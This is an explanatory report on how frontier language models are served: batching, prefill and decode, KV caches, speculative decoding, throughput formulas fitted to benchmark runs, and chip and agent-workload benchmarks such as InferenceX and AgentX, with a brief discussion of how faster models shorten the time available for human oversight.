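# The speed and cost of running frontier language models: hardware efficiency, deployment and the time left for human oversight

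## How language models are served, and what speed, price and efficiency mean

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. The weights stay fixed once training ends. Running the trained model on new input is called inference, and running it for customers is called serving. Serving a frontier model, one of the most capable available at a given date, takes racks of specialised chips, and each answer uses time, money and electricity.

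Speed, price and efficiency are all changing quickly. Lower prices make models worth using for tasks where nobody would have paid for one before, and faster answers let an AI system get further into a task before a person looks at it. Much of what seems odd about AI speeds and prices comes from how a server turns a request into an answer.

### From request to answer

A model handles text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, so 1,000 words come to roughly 1,300 tokens. A request goes first to a serving engine. According to the glossary entry *AI inference* from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, the engine schedules requests, manages memory, groups work and runs the calculations on one or more chips.

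The weights take up a lot of memory. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model (anyone with the hardware can run it). The model's 1 trillion weights fill 500 gigabytes at half a byte each.

Language models run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia or AMD, or on Google's Tensor Processing Units. These chips do arithmetic on one piece of silicon and store the model's weights beside it, in stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The weights have to move to the arithmetic units before the chip can multiply anything by them. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes that can move each second, has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Between 2012 and 2022, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold and their bandwidth only 17-fold, according to *Challenges and Research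 Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026).

That gap matters more in the second stage of answering a request than in the first. In the first stage, prefill, the chips process the whole input at once. This takes a lot of arithmetic for a single read of the weights, so the arithmetic units usually limit the speed. Prefill produces the first output token and a store of intermediate results, called the key-value cache or KV cache, which the model uses to generate later tokens. In the second stage, decode, the model writes the rest of the answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips fetch the weights and the KV cache again but do little arithmetic on them, so memory bandwidth limits the speed and the arithmetic units are idle much of the time.

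Without the KV cache, the model would have to reprocess all the preceding text for each new token. The cache takes up memory and grows with the text, so a long conversation is slower to continue than a short one. Agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor, depend heavily on the cache. When a tool returns a few new lines, the server can reuse the cache for everything before them and run prefill only on those lines. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) calls this shortened step "append prefill".

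### Many requests at once

Fetching 500 gigabytes of weights to produce one token for one person would be very wasteful, so servers read the weights once and use them to produce the next token for a whole batch of requests. Reiner Pope, who used to work on Google's chips and now heads the chip start-up MatX, estimates that serving without batches can cost a thousand times as much per token. In *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*, an April 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he describes a server that starts a batch about every 20 milliseconds, roughly the time a chip needs to read its entire memory once. Each batch starts whether or not it is full. A request that has just missed one waits for the next, so in the worst case its token arrives after 40 milliseconds.

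Under continuous batching, which a serving system named Orca introduced, a waiting request can replace a finished one after each token, so no request has to wait for the longest answer in the batch. One very long prompt can still delay the other requests, because its prefill stalls their decode steps. According to *GAUSS* (2026), a study of how to simulate such servers, the remedy is to cut the prompt into chunks and process them between decode steps, which somewhat reduces total output.

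"Speed" has two meanings because servers handle requests in batches. In round numbers from Pope's example, a server processes 2,000 requests in a batch and completes about 64 steps a second. Each user receives 64 tokens a second, or about 48 words, which is the per-user speed. The server produces 2,000 × 64 = 128,000 tokens a second in total, which is its throughput. If the operator doubles the batch and each step then takes 50% longer, per-user speed drops to about 43 tokens a second, while throughput from the same machines rises by a third, to about 171,000.

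Real hardware behaves the same way. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis ran a coding-agent workload with the model Kimi K3 on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked GPUs, and published the results in *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72*. When each user received 30 tokens a second, each GPU processed 6,234 tokens a second at a cost of 8.3 cents per million. When each user received 150 tokens a second, each GPU processed only 1,247, and the cost rose about fivefold, to 41 cents per million. (The totals count input and output tokens together, so dividing them by the per-user speed does not give the number of users.) Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *InferenceMAX*, compare the choice to one between a city bus and a Ferrari. The two may cost about the same to own, but the bus spreads the expense over dozens of passengers.

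### Measuring the wait

Per-user speed does not include the wait before output begins. Time to first token measures that wait, which is mostly queueing and prefill. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, so its first token may be the start of reasoning that the user often cannot see. Artificial Analysis, a company that times AI providers' public services, therefore also reports time to first answer token, which includes the reasoning.

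Output speeds published on different dates may not be comparable, because the definition has changed. Under Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, output speed has covered the whole request since 3 November 2026, from sending it to receiving the last token. Before then it left out the initial wait. If an answer of 1,000 tokens starts after 10 seconds and then streams at 100 tokens a second, its output speed is 100 tokens a second under the old definition and 50 under the new one. Output speed also counts reasoning tokens, so a model can score well on it while the user is still waiting for visible text.

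Throughput figures can also mislead, because a server may reach its maximum throughput only at a load where users wait too long for a commercial operator to run it that way. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) therefore also reports "goodput", the rate of completed requests that meet targets for both the wait before the first token and the gaps between later ones.

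### Work per dollar and work per watt

A GPU costs its owner or renter a roughly fixed sum per hour, so the cost of a token is that sum divided by the number of tokens the GPU produces in an hour. In the Kimi K3 tests, when each user received 50 tokens a second, each GPU handled 4,579 tokens a second, or 16.5 million an hour. At $1.86 per GPU per hour, a million tokens cost 11 cents to process. The price a provider charges per token has to cover its other expenses as well as the cost of running the chips, and providers usually set separate prices for input, cached input and output.

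Work per watt is calculated in the same way as cost per token, with a data centre's power supply in place of the hourly bill. SemiAnalysis quotes it as tokens a second per megawatt. Its chip comparison for the Kimi K2.5 to K2.7 models shows Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack at several operating points, ranging from about 1,200 simultaneous requests to about 26. Between those two points, throughput per chip and tokens per megawatt both fell 14-fold, while the cost per million tokens rose 14-fold, from 6 cents to 88. All three changed by the same factor because they are calculated from the same throughput, with a fixed price and a fixed power allowance. Chen and colleagues calculate that allowance by adding up the equipment's maximum rated draw, but a chip that is waiting for memory draws less.

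"Hardware efficiency" covers useful inference work both per dollar and per watt, and it means little unless the per-user speed is known. The two measures diverge only when comparing different machines. The same analysts estimate that electricity and rented floor space make up less than a fifth of the total cost of ownership, so a chip that produces 20% fewer tokens per megawatt costs less than 5% more per token, all else equal. That difference matters little to an operator who can always buy more power, but an operator whose site has a fixed grid connection loses 20% of its output.

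### Why fast, cheap tokens can add up to a slow, expensive task

The price of a task depends as much on the number of tokens used as on the price of each token, so a model with cheaper tokens can cost more per task. *OckBench* (2025) tested reasoning efficiency and found that the small model Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200 tokens per problem and got 21.5% right, while the much larger Qwen3.5-397B averaged 26,200 tokens and got 67.5% right. The small model therefore used about 540,000 tokens per correct answer, compared with 39,000 for the large one, and its tokens would have to be about 14 times cheaper for the two to cost the same per correct answer.

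Reasoning models account for much of this. Hill-Smith and Cameron (2025), in *Trends Across the AI Frontier*, reported that GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, needed 7 million output tokens to complete their company's set of evaluations. The reasoning model o4-mini needed 72 million, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 130 million. GPT-4.1 typically took 4.7 seconds to give a full answer, while o4-mini took over 40. Customers pay for reasoning tokens at the output rate even when the provider hides them. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that these tokens made up a median 94.7% of the cost across benchmark runs with reasoning switched on, though the share was lower for tasks with long written answers. Buyers can often turn the amount of reasoning up or down, so the same model at the same list price can produce different bills (*The Price of Thinking*, 2026).

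Agents add further delays because each step has to wait for the one before it. Hill-Smith and Cameron calculate that 30 model calls in a row take five minutes at 10 seconds a call, or half a minute at one second. This excludes the time spent running tools, such as a coding agent's tests. In *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026), tool execution took between 13% and 48% of the total time, depending on the task and on the harness, the software that carries out the model's actions. At 48%, generating tokens instantly would cut the total time by only about half.

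For the coding agents in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), 90% to 94% of all tokens were cached input, the same history read back in at every step. Output was about 3% of the tokens but half of the cost at Kimi K3's list prices. Elapsed time also varies considerably between systems. In a preliminary study for *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 took a mean of 85 minutes on tasks that involved rebuilding existing programs, and GPT-5.5 took 17.5. The gap reflects the models, their harnesses and the servers together, so it could not have been predicted from tokens per second.

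### Faster copies and more copies

When chips improve, an operator can run each copy of a model faster or run more copies at the old speed. A copy here means one stream of work, such as one agent working on one task. The copies in a batch share one set of weights in memory.

Running more copies of an agent does not always substitute for running one copy faster. An agent that has to write 300,000 tokens in sequence needs about 2 hours 47 minutes at 30 tokens a second and 33 minutes at 150, excluding time spent on tools. Adding four more agents at the slower speed would not shorten this, though it helps when the work divides into independent parts or when several attempts at the same problem raise the odds that one succeeds. One copy running at five times the speed can also do those separate jobs one after another in the time that five slow copies need side by side. Higher speed is therefore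 more versatile than more copies, but it costs more per token. Some customers pay for it anyway. While interviewing Pope, Patel mentioned coding products with a "fast mode" that streams tokens at 2.5 times the speed for 6 times the price. Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026) report in *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* that OpenAI and other laboratories are evaluating chips designed to put per-user speed ahead of batched throughput.

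Running a model faster and running more copies of it create different problems for human supervisors. The oversight window is the time between the start of a mistaken or harmful course of action and the point at which nobody can stop or undo it. A faster copy shortens the window on its own task, so a supervisor who checks every half hour finds more already done. Extra copies at the original speed don't shorten any window, but they add more windows to watch. More reviewers or automated monitors could in principle handle the extra copies, but they help less with a faster copy if each reviewer still needs ten minutes to understand what happened.

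Three questions remain. The first is how fast speed and cost are changing when each is measured separately. Hill-Smith and Cameron's figure, a more than 100-fold fall in two years in the cost of GPT-4-level performance, is for a fixed level of ability and gives little indication of what the newest model costs to use. The second is how cheaper and faster tokens affect deployment and capability, including whether operators use the gains to run models faster, run more copies or save money. The third is how much time remains for human oversight, given that people read no faster than before.

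## Calculating speed and cost from the properties of chip and model

You can estimate how fast a chip will run a model from the chip's arithmetic speed, its memory bandwidth and the model's design, using only multiplication and division. Epoch AI did this in May 2026 as a step towards estimating how many tokens the world's Nvidia chips could produce. Its worked example is Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 NVL72, the rack of 72 linked GPUs that SemiAnalysis also tested.

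The rack is rated to perform 720 quadrillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers and to read 576 terabytes a second from its high-bandwidth memory. Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which much of the network is divided into separate blocks called experts. A router sends each token to only a few experts, so each token uses about 32 billion weights. But the tokens in a large batch together use nearly every expert, so the rack has to read all 1 trillion weights at each step.

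Epoch AI assumes that a typical request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and uses inputs of 25,000 and 128,000 tokens to represent agents. It estimates the time for each stage as either the time to do the arithmetic or the time to move the data, whichever is longer. Adding the two times would seldom change the estimate much, because one is usually far longer than the other. When they are similar, the chips can do both jobs at once, for example by loading the weights for the next layer of the network while computing the current one.

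### Arithmetic limits prefill and memory limits decode

In prefill, each input token needs one multiplication and one addition for each of the 32 billion weights it uses, or 64 billion operations. For 8,000 tokens that comes to 512 trillion operations, which take the rack about 0.7 milliseconds. Attention, the calculation in which the model relates each token to the ones before it, brings the total to about 1 millisecond per user. With one user, data movement takes about as long. Reading 500 gigabytes at 576 terabytes a second takes 0.87 milliseconds, and writing the user's KV cache, about 280 megabytes, adds only 0.0005 milliseconds. The whole batch shares one read, so with 100 users arithmetic takes about 100 milliseconds and data movement still takes less than one.

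During decode, reading from memory takes longer than arithmetic, because the rack reads the weights again for every token. An answer of 1,000 tokens requires 1,000 reads of the weights, which take 868 milliseconds. Each user adds about 0.5 milliseconds for 1,000 reads of their own KV cache and about 0.3 milliseconds for arithmetic, so reading takes longer at any batch size.

The gap would be wider still if Kimi K2.6 did not use multi-head latent attention, which stores the KV cache in compressed form. This method takes about four times as much attention arithmetic during decode, but the chip reads much less data from memory.

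### Filling the idle time

If a rack finished all its prefill before it started decoding, its memory connections would sit idle in the first stage and its arithmetic units in the second. Chunked prefill, the technique of cutting up long prompts so that they don't stall other users, also fills those gaps, because the chunks run alongside the decode steps of requests already under way. The total time is then the larger of all the arithmetic and all the data movement, across both stages. For a batch of B users, in milliseconds:

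time = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B)

The rack's throughput is the batch's output divided by this time. The table shows the results for several batch sizes, before allowing for real-world losses.

| Users in the batch | Moving data (ms) | Arithmetic (ms) | Rack's output (tokens/s) | Each user's speed (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 870 | 1.5 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 919 | 150 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
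| 400 | 1,069 | 600 | 374,000 | 935 |
| 869 | 1,304 | 1,304 | 667,000 | 767 |
| 1,500 | 1,619 | 2,250 | 667,000 | 444 |

Adding users raises throughput steeply at first because they all share the same 869 milliseconds of weight reading. At about 870 users, arithmetic takes as long as data movement. Beyond that point, adding users doesn't raise the rack's throughput, and each user gets tokens more slowly.

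The gain from chunked prefill is largest at the same point. A batch of 869 users takes 2.17 seconds with the stages separate and 1.30 seconds with them overlapped, which raises the rack's output by two-thirds. With 100 users the gain is only 11%, because there is little prefill to overlap with decoding. The overlap is also less complete in practice than in the formula, because prompt chunks can share the multiplication by the weights with decode steps, but each user's attention needs its own calculation. Epoch AI allows for this in its final figures.

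The figure of 870 users is less certain than it looks. Epoch AI first gives the decode arithmetic as 0.3 milliseconds per user but uses 0.5 when it combines the stages. With 0.3, the crossover would be at about 1,090 users. Reiner Pope, in his lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast, got about 2,000 for a DeepSeek model. He compared only the time to read the weights with the time to multiply by them, leaving out attention and prefill. Both add arithmetic, and prompts of 8,000 tokens add a lot of it, so the arithmetic units reach their limit with fewer users.

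Longer prompts lower the crossover sharply, to about 130 users at 25,000 input tokens. Tripling the prompt length triples the multiplication by the weights and roughly triples the cache reading, but the attention arithmetic in prefill grows nine- or tenfold, since three times as many tokens each attend to three times as much text. The crossover is the 869 milliseconds of weight reading divided by the difference between the time for each user's arithmetic and the time for each user's own data movement. That difference is 1 millisecond at 8,000 tokens, and a crossover at 130 users implies that it is nearly 7 milliseconds at 25,000.

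### Guessing several tokens ahead

Like chunked prefill, speculative decoding puts idle arithmetic units to work, but on the same user's answer instead of another user's prompt. A small, fast draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which it can do because the proposed tokens are already available, as they are in a prompt. The large model accepts each token with a probability that depends on how likely the token was under both models. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement for the rejected token. These rules give the output the same probabilities as if the large model had written everything alone, so in principle there is no loss of quality.

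The saving comes from reading the weights and the KV cache once per pass instead of once per token. If the draft is k tokens long and the large model accepts each draft token with probability a, a pass yields (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a) tokens on average. In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) estimated acceptance rates of 70% to 90% for pairs of large and small Llama models. At 80%, a three-token draft yields an average of 2.95 tokens per pass.

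That is close to Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI puts the gain in decode throughput at a factor of 3 for a fixed batch size, and the gain for whole requests at 1.6 to 2, because speculative decoding doesn't speed up prefill. The simple formula gives gains in this range for batches of about 350 to 460 users. At 869 users it gives no gain, because the arithmetic units have no idle time. In the formula, speculative decoding doesn't raise the rack's maximum output, but it lets the rack reach that maximum with about 220 users instead of 870, so each user gets a much faster answer. Today, extra layers built into the large model often do the drafting, and they work the same way.

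The factor of 3 assumes that drafting costs next to nothing and that checking the drafts uses only spare arithmetic. Neither holds on a busy server. Kong, Shavit and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*, worked out how the gain changes with load. They divide the time a request takes into a fixed part and a part that grows with the number of other requests on the server. To find that number they use Little's law, under which the average number of requests in a system equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one stays. The time per request is then

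time = fixed part / (1 − arrival rate × load-dependent part)

and it climbs steeply as the server nears capacity. They ran the open-source serving engine vLLM at nine request rates, with drafts of 1 to 10 tokens and acceptance rates that they set themselves, between 50% and 100%. Speculative decoding always shrank the fixed part. It usually increased the load-dependent part, except at acceptance rates that they describe as often unrealistically high.

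In a hypothetical case where speculative decoding halves the fixed part and adds 20% to the load-dependent part, answers arrive twice as fast on an idle server. They arrive 1.6 times as fast at half of the server's capacity and no faster at 71%. Above that, speculative decoding slows them down. The draft length that works best on an idle server is too long for a busy one.

In tests on real serving engines, speculative decoding gave a smaller speedup at larger batch sizes, but the size of the drop varied. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, found that one common method sped up an 8-billion-weight Llama model 1.73-fold on school maths problems with one request at a time, and 1.21-fold with 128. On most workloads they still saw some gain at every batch size. *AgentSpec* (2026), which tested a coding agent running on the similarly small Qwen-3-8B, reports a 2.5-fold gain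 for single requests but a loss once the maximum batch size passed 32. Neither paper tested a trillion-weight model on a rack.

Recent model designs also leave less idle arithmetic to exploit. Finn, in *The economics of speculative decoding*, analyzes DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which sends each token to 6 of 256 experts. In a small batch, a draft token often needs experts that no other token is using, so the chip has to read extra weights to check it. This penalty shrinks as the batch grows well beyond about 40 tokens. The compressed KV cache causes a more persistent problem. It reduces memory reads so much that checking even one draft token makes arithmetic the bottleneck in attention. Kimi K2.6 uses the same family of attention, so Epoch AI's factor of 3 may be too high. But Finn's result may slightly overstate the problem, because it assumes 16-bit attention arithmetic. Epoch AI assumes 8-bit,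 at which the chip computes twice as fast and could still check one draft token without taking extra time. Finn adds that spreading the experts over many GPUs, as large operators do, reduces the penalty from the extra weights.

### Fitting the formulas to 111 real runs

With all of this included, Epoch AI estimates that the rack could produce 610,000 output tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts. A few paragraphs later it gives the figure as 640,000, but 610,000 is the better starting point because it is consistent with Epoch AI's total for all the world's racks.

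Real racks don't reach the speed that the formulas predict from peak specifications. Epoch AI therefore added three unknowns: the share of peak arithmetic speed that the hardware achieves, the share of peak bandwidth, and a fixed delay at every step. It estimated them from 111 of SemiAnalysis' test runs on Nvidia GPUs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same architecture as K2.6. It chose the values that brought the predicted time to first token and time per later token closest to the measurements, judged by the median error so that a few badly configured runs would not distort the result. The three unknowns can be estimated separately because they matter under different conditions. The fixed delay, for instance, matters most in small batches, where few users share it.

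The best fit was 65% of peak arithmetic speed, 30% of peak bandwidth and 5 milliseconds of delay per step. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it reflects the time the GPUs spend sending data to each other, which the formulas leave out.

These corrections lower the estimate by about a third, from 610,000 to 400,000 tokens a second. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the arithmetic correction (65% of 610,000 is 397,000), because arithmetic limits speed at this batch size. The corrections are much larger at small batches. Across the test runs, the uncorrected formulas overestimated performance fivefold on average.

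The 400,000 figure is still an extrapolation, since the biggest runs in the data fell far short of a full rack's output. SemiAnalysis measured the GB200 rack at 8,980 tokens a second per GPU with this family of models, at 64 tokens a second per user. The company prices its results per million total tokens, so the count very probably includes input. With eight input tokens for each output token, that leaves about 1,000 output tokens a second per GPU, or 72,000 for the rack. Epoch AI sets a lower minimum speed of 35 tokens a second per user, and slower service allows bigger batches, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. But a gap of more than fivefold is a good reason to treat 400,000 as an upper estimate.

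### The fastest that one user can go

The same fit gives a limit on per-user speed. Reading the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds at full bandwidth and 2.9 milliseconds at 30% of it. Adding the 5 milliseconds of delay to the 2.9 gives 7.9 milliseconds per token, or about 127 tokens per second. Smaller batches can't raise a user's speed above this as long as the rack reads every weight at every step.

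A user who had the rack almost alone could get tokens somewhat faster. With fewer than about 100 users, some experts have no tokens to process and the rack can skip them. A single user's token needs only about 16 gigabytes of weights, which take 0.1 milliseconds to read even at the lower bandwidth. The 5-millisecond delay remains, so the limit is just under 200 tokens a second, at a very high cost per token.

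Speculative decoding avoids the limit by producing several tokens per step. Clarifai (2026), a company that hosts models, claims 414 tokens a second for Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia's B200 GPUs, using speculative decoding and its own low-level code. That is a little over three times 127, roughly as expected if drafts yield about three tokens a step and the custom code reduces the delay somewhat.

### Why more chips do not simply buy more speed

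Most of the 7.9 milliseconds is delay rather than reading. This is the central point of the paper Erdil wrote at Epoch AI, which appeared a year before the Epoch AI article. *Inference Economics of Language Models*, Epoch AI's summary of the paper, says that a few years earlier a model that wrote 10 tokens a second was fast enough, because people read at about that speed. With reasoning models and agents, that was no longer enough, and Erdil set out to calculate how much more speed a provider could get by paying more per token.

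Each calculation in a language model is a multiplication of large tables of numbers, and chips can divide that work along three dimensions. In theory, eight times as many chips could run a model four times as fast, with each chip half as productive. Every doubling of the cost per token would then quadruple the speed, indefinitely.

Delay in the network between chips puts a stop to this. After each piece of work, the GPUs have to combine their partial results, and with more GPUs involved, the messages take more hops. Erdil's simplest version of the theory gives the time per token as

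layers × 4 exchanges × 2 microseconds × (√N − 1) + weight-reading time / N

where N is the number of GPUs. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and a single H100 GPU would need about 42 milliseconds to read its weights at 16-bit precision. On 8 GPUs the exchanges take 1.2 milliseconds and the reading 5.3, for about 155 tokens a second. On 26 GPUs they take 2.6 and 1.6 milliseconds, and the speed rises to about 235. On 100 GPUs the reading falls to 0.4 milliseconds but the exchanges take 5.8, and the speed is back down to about 160. There is a best number of chips even for a customer to whom money is no object.

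The theory gives two rules of thumb. Speed falls with the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times the size runs at about half the speed. In Google's published results for its PaLM models, the 540-billion-weight version took 32 milliseconds a token and the 8-billion version took 4, an eightfold difference that is close to the 8.2 the rule predicts. Speed also rises with only the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth makes a model about 26% faster. Most of the benefit of better memory is cheaper tokens or bigger batches. Comparing three generations of Nvidia chips up to the H100, Erdil found that each new one gave about 25% more speed at the same cost per token. That comparison doesn't include racks like the GB200's, which directly link 72 GPUs instead of the 8 in earlier systems.

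Erdil's fuller model also counts network bandwidth and the delay in starting each calculation on the chip. Assuming an H100 costs $2 an hour, it searches over batch sizes and numbers of GPUs for the fastest setup at each cost per token. This gives a curve of speed against cost for each language model, and a provider can choose any point on it but needs better hardware or software to get more speed at the same cost. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erdil judged the commercially sensible point to be 35 tokens a second at $6.54 per million tokens. Speculative decoding moved that point to 71 tokens a second at $7.33, so Erdil thinks providers that don't use it would struggle to compete.

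To choose a sensible trade-off between speed and cost, Erdil had to guess how much customers value speed. The speeds that providers offered fitted best if a token's value rises with the cube of its speed, so that a customer would pay eight times as much for tokens that arrive twice as fast. On that assumption, tokens from the "fast mode" that Patel described to Pope, which is 2.5 times as fast for 6 times the price, would be worth about 16 times as much to customers. However, Erdil got the exponent by fitting a theory to 2024 data, not by asking customers.

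For long inputs, the design of the model matters more than the chip. Mistral Large 2, which stores its KV cache in a more conventional way than Kimi K2.6, has to read 36 gigabytes of cache for each new token when the context is 100,000 tokens long. Erdil calculates that this reading alone costs about $6 per million output tokens, and that larger batches don't reduce this cost because users can't share a cache. Models with compressed caches avoid most of that cost, but arithmetic starts to limit them earlier, in contexts as short as 10,000 tokens. The same effect lowers Epoch AI's crossover to 130 users.

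### Putting the memory on the chip

Groq and Cerebras increase per-user speed by putting the memory on the same silicon as the arithmetic units instead of beside it, which makes the memory far faster to read. A Groq chip reads its memory at up to 80 terabytes a second, compared with 3.3 for an H100.

By Erdil's cube-root rule, a 24-fold increase in bandwidth should increase speed a little under threefold, and in the 2024 data Groq's service was 2 to 3 times faster than the fastest provider using Nvidia chips. By Epoch AI's fitted figures for Kimi K2.6, the limit would rise only from 127 to 200 tokens a second if the rack could read the weights instantly and nothing else changed, because the 5-millisecond delay would remain. Much higher speeds require cutting the delay as well. Cerebras, whose chip is an entire silicon wafer, keeps much of the traffic between arithmetic units on one piece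 of silicon. The company claims 981 tokens a second for Kimi K2.6, according to gentic.news, which took the figure from a social media post.

The fast memory behind this speed takes up a lot of silicon, which limits how much each chip can hold. A Groq chip holds about 230 megabytes, so storing Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes of weights would take about 2,200 chips. A Cerebras wafer holds 44 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 12 wafers. Together they hold 528 gigabytes, which leaves 28 gigabytes for KV caches, enough for about 100 users with 8,000 tokens of context each or 6 users with 128,000. The GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of memory, enough for tens of thousands of users with 8,000 tokens each.

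An operator has to buy or rent all of those chips before serving the first customer. Groq keeps them busy with pipelining, in which each chip runs one slice of the model, passes its result to the next chip and starts on another user's token. This lets many small memories work as one large one, but it doesn't make room for more conversations, so fewer customers share the cost of the hardware than on a GPU rack. The approach is better suited to small models and to customers who will pay extra for speed.

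### What the calculations leave out

Calculations like these give a curve of possible speeds and costs, but not the point on it that a provider has chosen. That choice depends on demand, how full the servers are and what customers will pay, and providers rarely publish their batch sizes or draft lengths. Epoch AI thinks most large providers use speculative decoding, but that is an inference.

Speed and cost also depend on the type of request. Epoch AI treats every request as a single question with a fresh prompt, which it acknowledges is a simplification. Coding agents mostly resend text that is already in the cache, so their requests need very little prefill. The arithmetic units then have less to do, and reading long caches takes most of the time. The crossover at 130 users assumes that the rack processes every prompt from scratch, so it probably understates how many agents could share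 a rack before arithmetic became the limit.

The fitted values are also specific to one model design running on one company's chips with the software of early 2026, and better software could change them within months. The calculation uses the same values for every batch size and hardware setup.

The biggest gap is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the details of their flagship models that the formulas require: the number of weights, the share that each token uses, the numerical precision and the type of attention. Erdil's estimate for GPT-4 relies on an outside analysts' report from 2023. Epoch AI estimates the size of GPT-5.5 from its price per output token, which is 7.5 times that of Kimi K2.6. It guesses that OpenAI keeps half of the price as gross margin while Kimi's developer sells at close to cost, and concludes that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger. Because this estimate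 is based on the price, it can't be used to explain the price.

The uncertainty greatly affects the results. A model with 5 trillion weights at the same precision would take 14.5 milliseconds to read at Epoch AI's fitted bandwidth. Adding the 5-millisecond delay would limit it to about 51 tokens a second on the same rack, compared with 127 for Kimi K2.6. A closed model that runs at 60 tokens a second could therefore either be Kimi's size and on a crowded server, or be a much larger model that relies on speculative decoding.

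## Tests of chips and serving systems

Tests on real hardware replace much of the guesswork in these calculations with measurements. The tester loads an open-weight model onto a machine, sends it a known set of requests, and records how many tokens the machine produces and how fast each user receives them. SemiAnalysis runs a public series of these tests, launched in October 2025 as InferenceMAX and later renamed InferenceX.

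Chen and colleagues built the first version around three kinds of request: chat (about 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out), reasoning (1,000 in and 8,000 out) and summarising (8,000 in and 1,000 out). The prompts were random text, so no request could reuse another's KV cache. For each chip, the test software kept a fixed number of requests running, measured throughput and per-user speed, and repeated this with more requests to produce a curve of throughput against speed. The tests ran every night on hundreds of Nvidia and AMD chips, because serving software improves from week to week.

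The tests can only use models whose weights are public. Chen and colleagues chose DeepSeek's large model because they think its design is closest to that of GPT-4o and GPT-5. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a stand-in for GPT-5 mini. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how closely these models match the ones they stand in for.

Nvidia and AMD provided machines and submitted the settings for their own chips, so the results show what a chip can do when its maker has helped to tune it. Nvidia's settings for DeepSeek included a warm-up phase, which AMD hadn't realised was allowed. SemiAnalysis took the blame for not stating the rule, banned warm-ups and made the DeepSeek test up to five times longer so that slow starts would matter less.

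### Why the gain depends on the speed

Nvidia's recent chips include the Hopper generation, such as the H100 and H200, and the Blackwell generation, such as the B200 and GB200. The B300 and GB300 are upgraded Blackwell chips. The B models come in servers of eight GPUs and the GB models in racks of 72.

*InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compared these generations on DeepSeek R1. The best setups used disaggregated serving, in which one group of GPUs does the prefill and another does the decoding, so long prompts don't interrupt answers in progress. At 75 tokens a second per user, the GB200 had up to 55 times the performance of the H100. The GB300 had up to 100 times the H100's performance when it used 4-bit weights and the H100 used 8-bit weights, and 65 times when both used 8-bit weights.

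Ratios this large tend to arise near the top of the older chip's speed range. Suppose an old chip can serve 60 users at 20 tokens a second each, but only one user at 100. A new chip that serves 180 users at the lower speed and 40 at the higher one has 3 times the old chip's capacity in the first case and 40 times in the second. An operator who sells slow, cheap tokens would get only the threefold gain.

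The advantage of a large rack shrinks as the speed for each user rises. At 60 tokens a second per user, each GPU in the GB200 rack produced nearly three times as many tokens as a B200, although the two have the same memory bandwidth and the GB200 is only about 11% faster at arithmetic. Most of the gain comes from linking 72 GPUs instead of 8. At 130 tokens a second per user, Patel and colleagues found almost no difference in throughput, and the rack cost more per token. Batches at that speed are small enough to run on eight GPUs, so linking more brings little benefit.

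Later prices show the same reversal. The GB200 rack cost 175% more per token than the B200 when running the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro at 200 tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*. The two machines ran different serving software, which may explain part of the difference.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

Single questions with fresh prompts don't represent coding agents well. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) released a benchmark in August that replays recorded coding sessions. They have published the recordings, which they say cost more than $3 million to produce. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* report that the median session used to test Kimi K3 had 65 turns. The median turn had 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, or about 320 input tokens for every output token, compared with 8 in the summarising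 test.

In the AgentX recordings, a server with a perfect cache could reuse 99.2% of the input in the median case. With 140,000 tokens of input, that leaves about 1,100 tokens to process from scratch.

SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* explains that AgentX replays recorded sessions with made-up text in the prompts. The software keeps the subagents (extra agents that the main one starts to handle part of a task), the recorded lengths, the pauses between turns and the overlap between prompts. It also forces the model to write answers of the recorded length. The tester sets the number of live sessions, and the load rises and falls as agents pause and start subagents. A valid run lasts at least 15 minutes.

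The made-up text protects users' privacy, but it may distort the measured gain from speculative decoding, which drafts tokens ahead and works best on predictable text. Invented prompts may lead to answers that are easier or harder to predict than real code, so AgentX is a better guide to caching and scheduling than to this gain.

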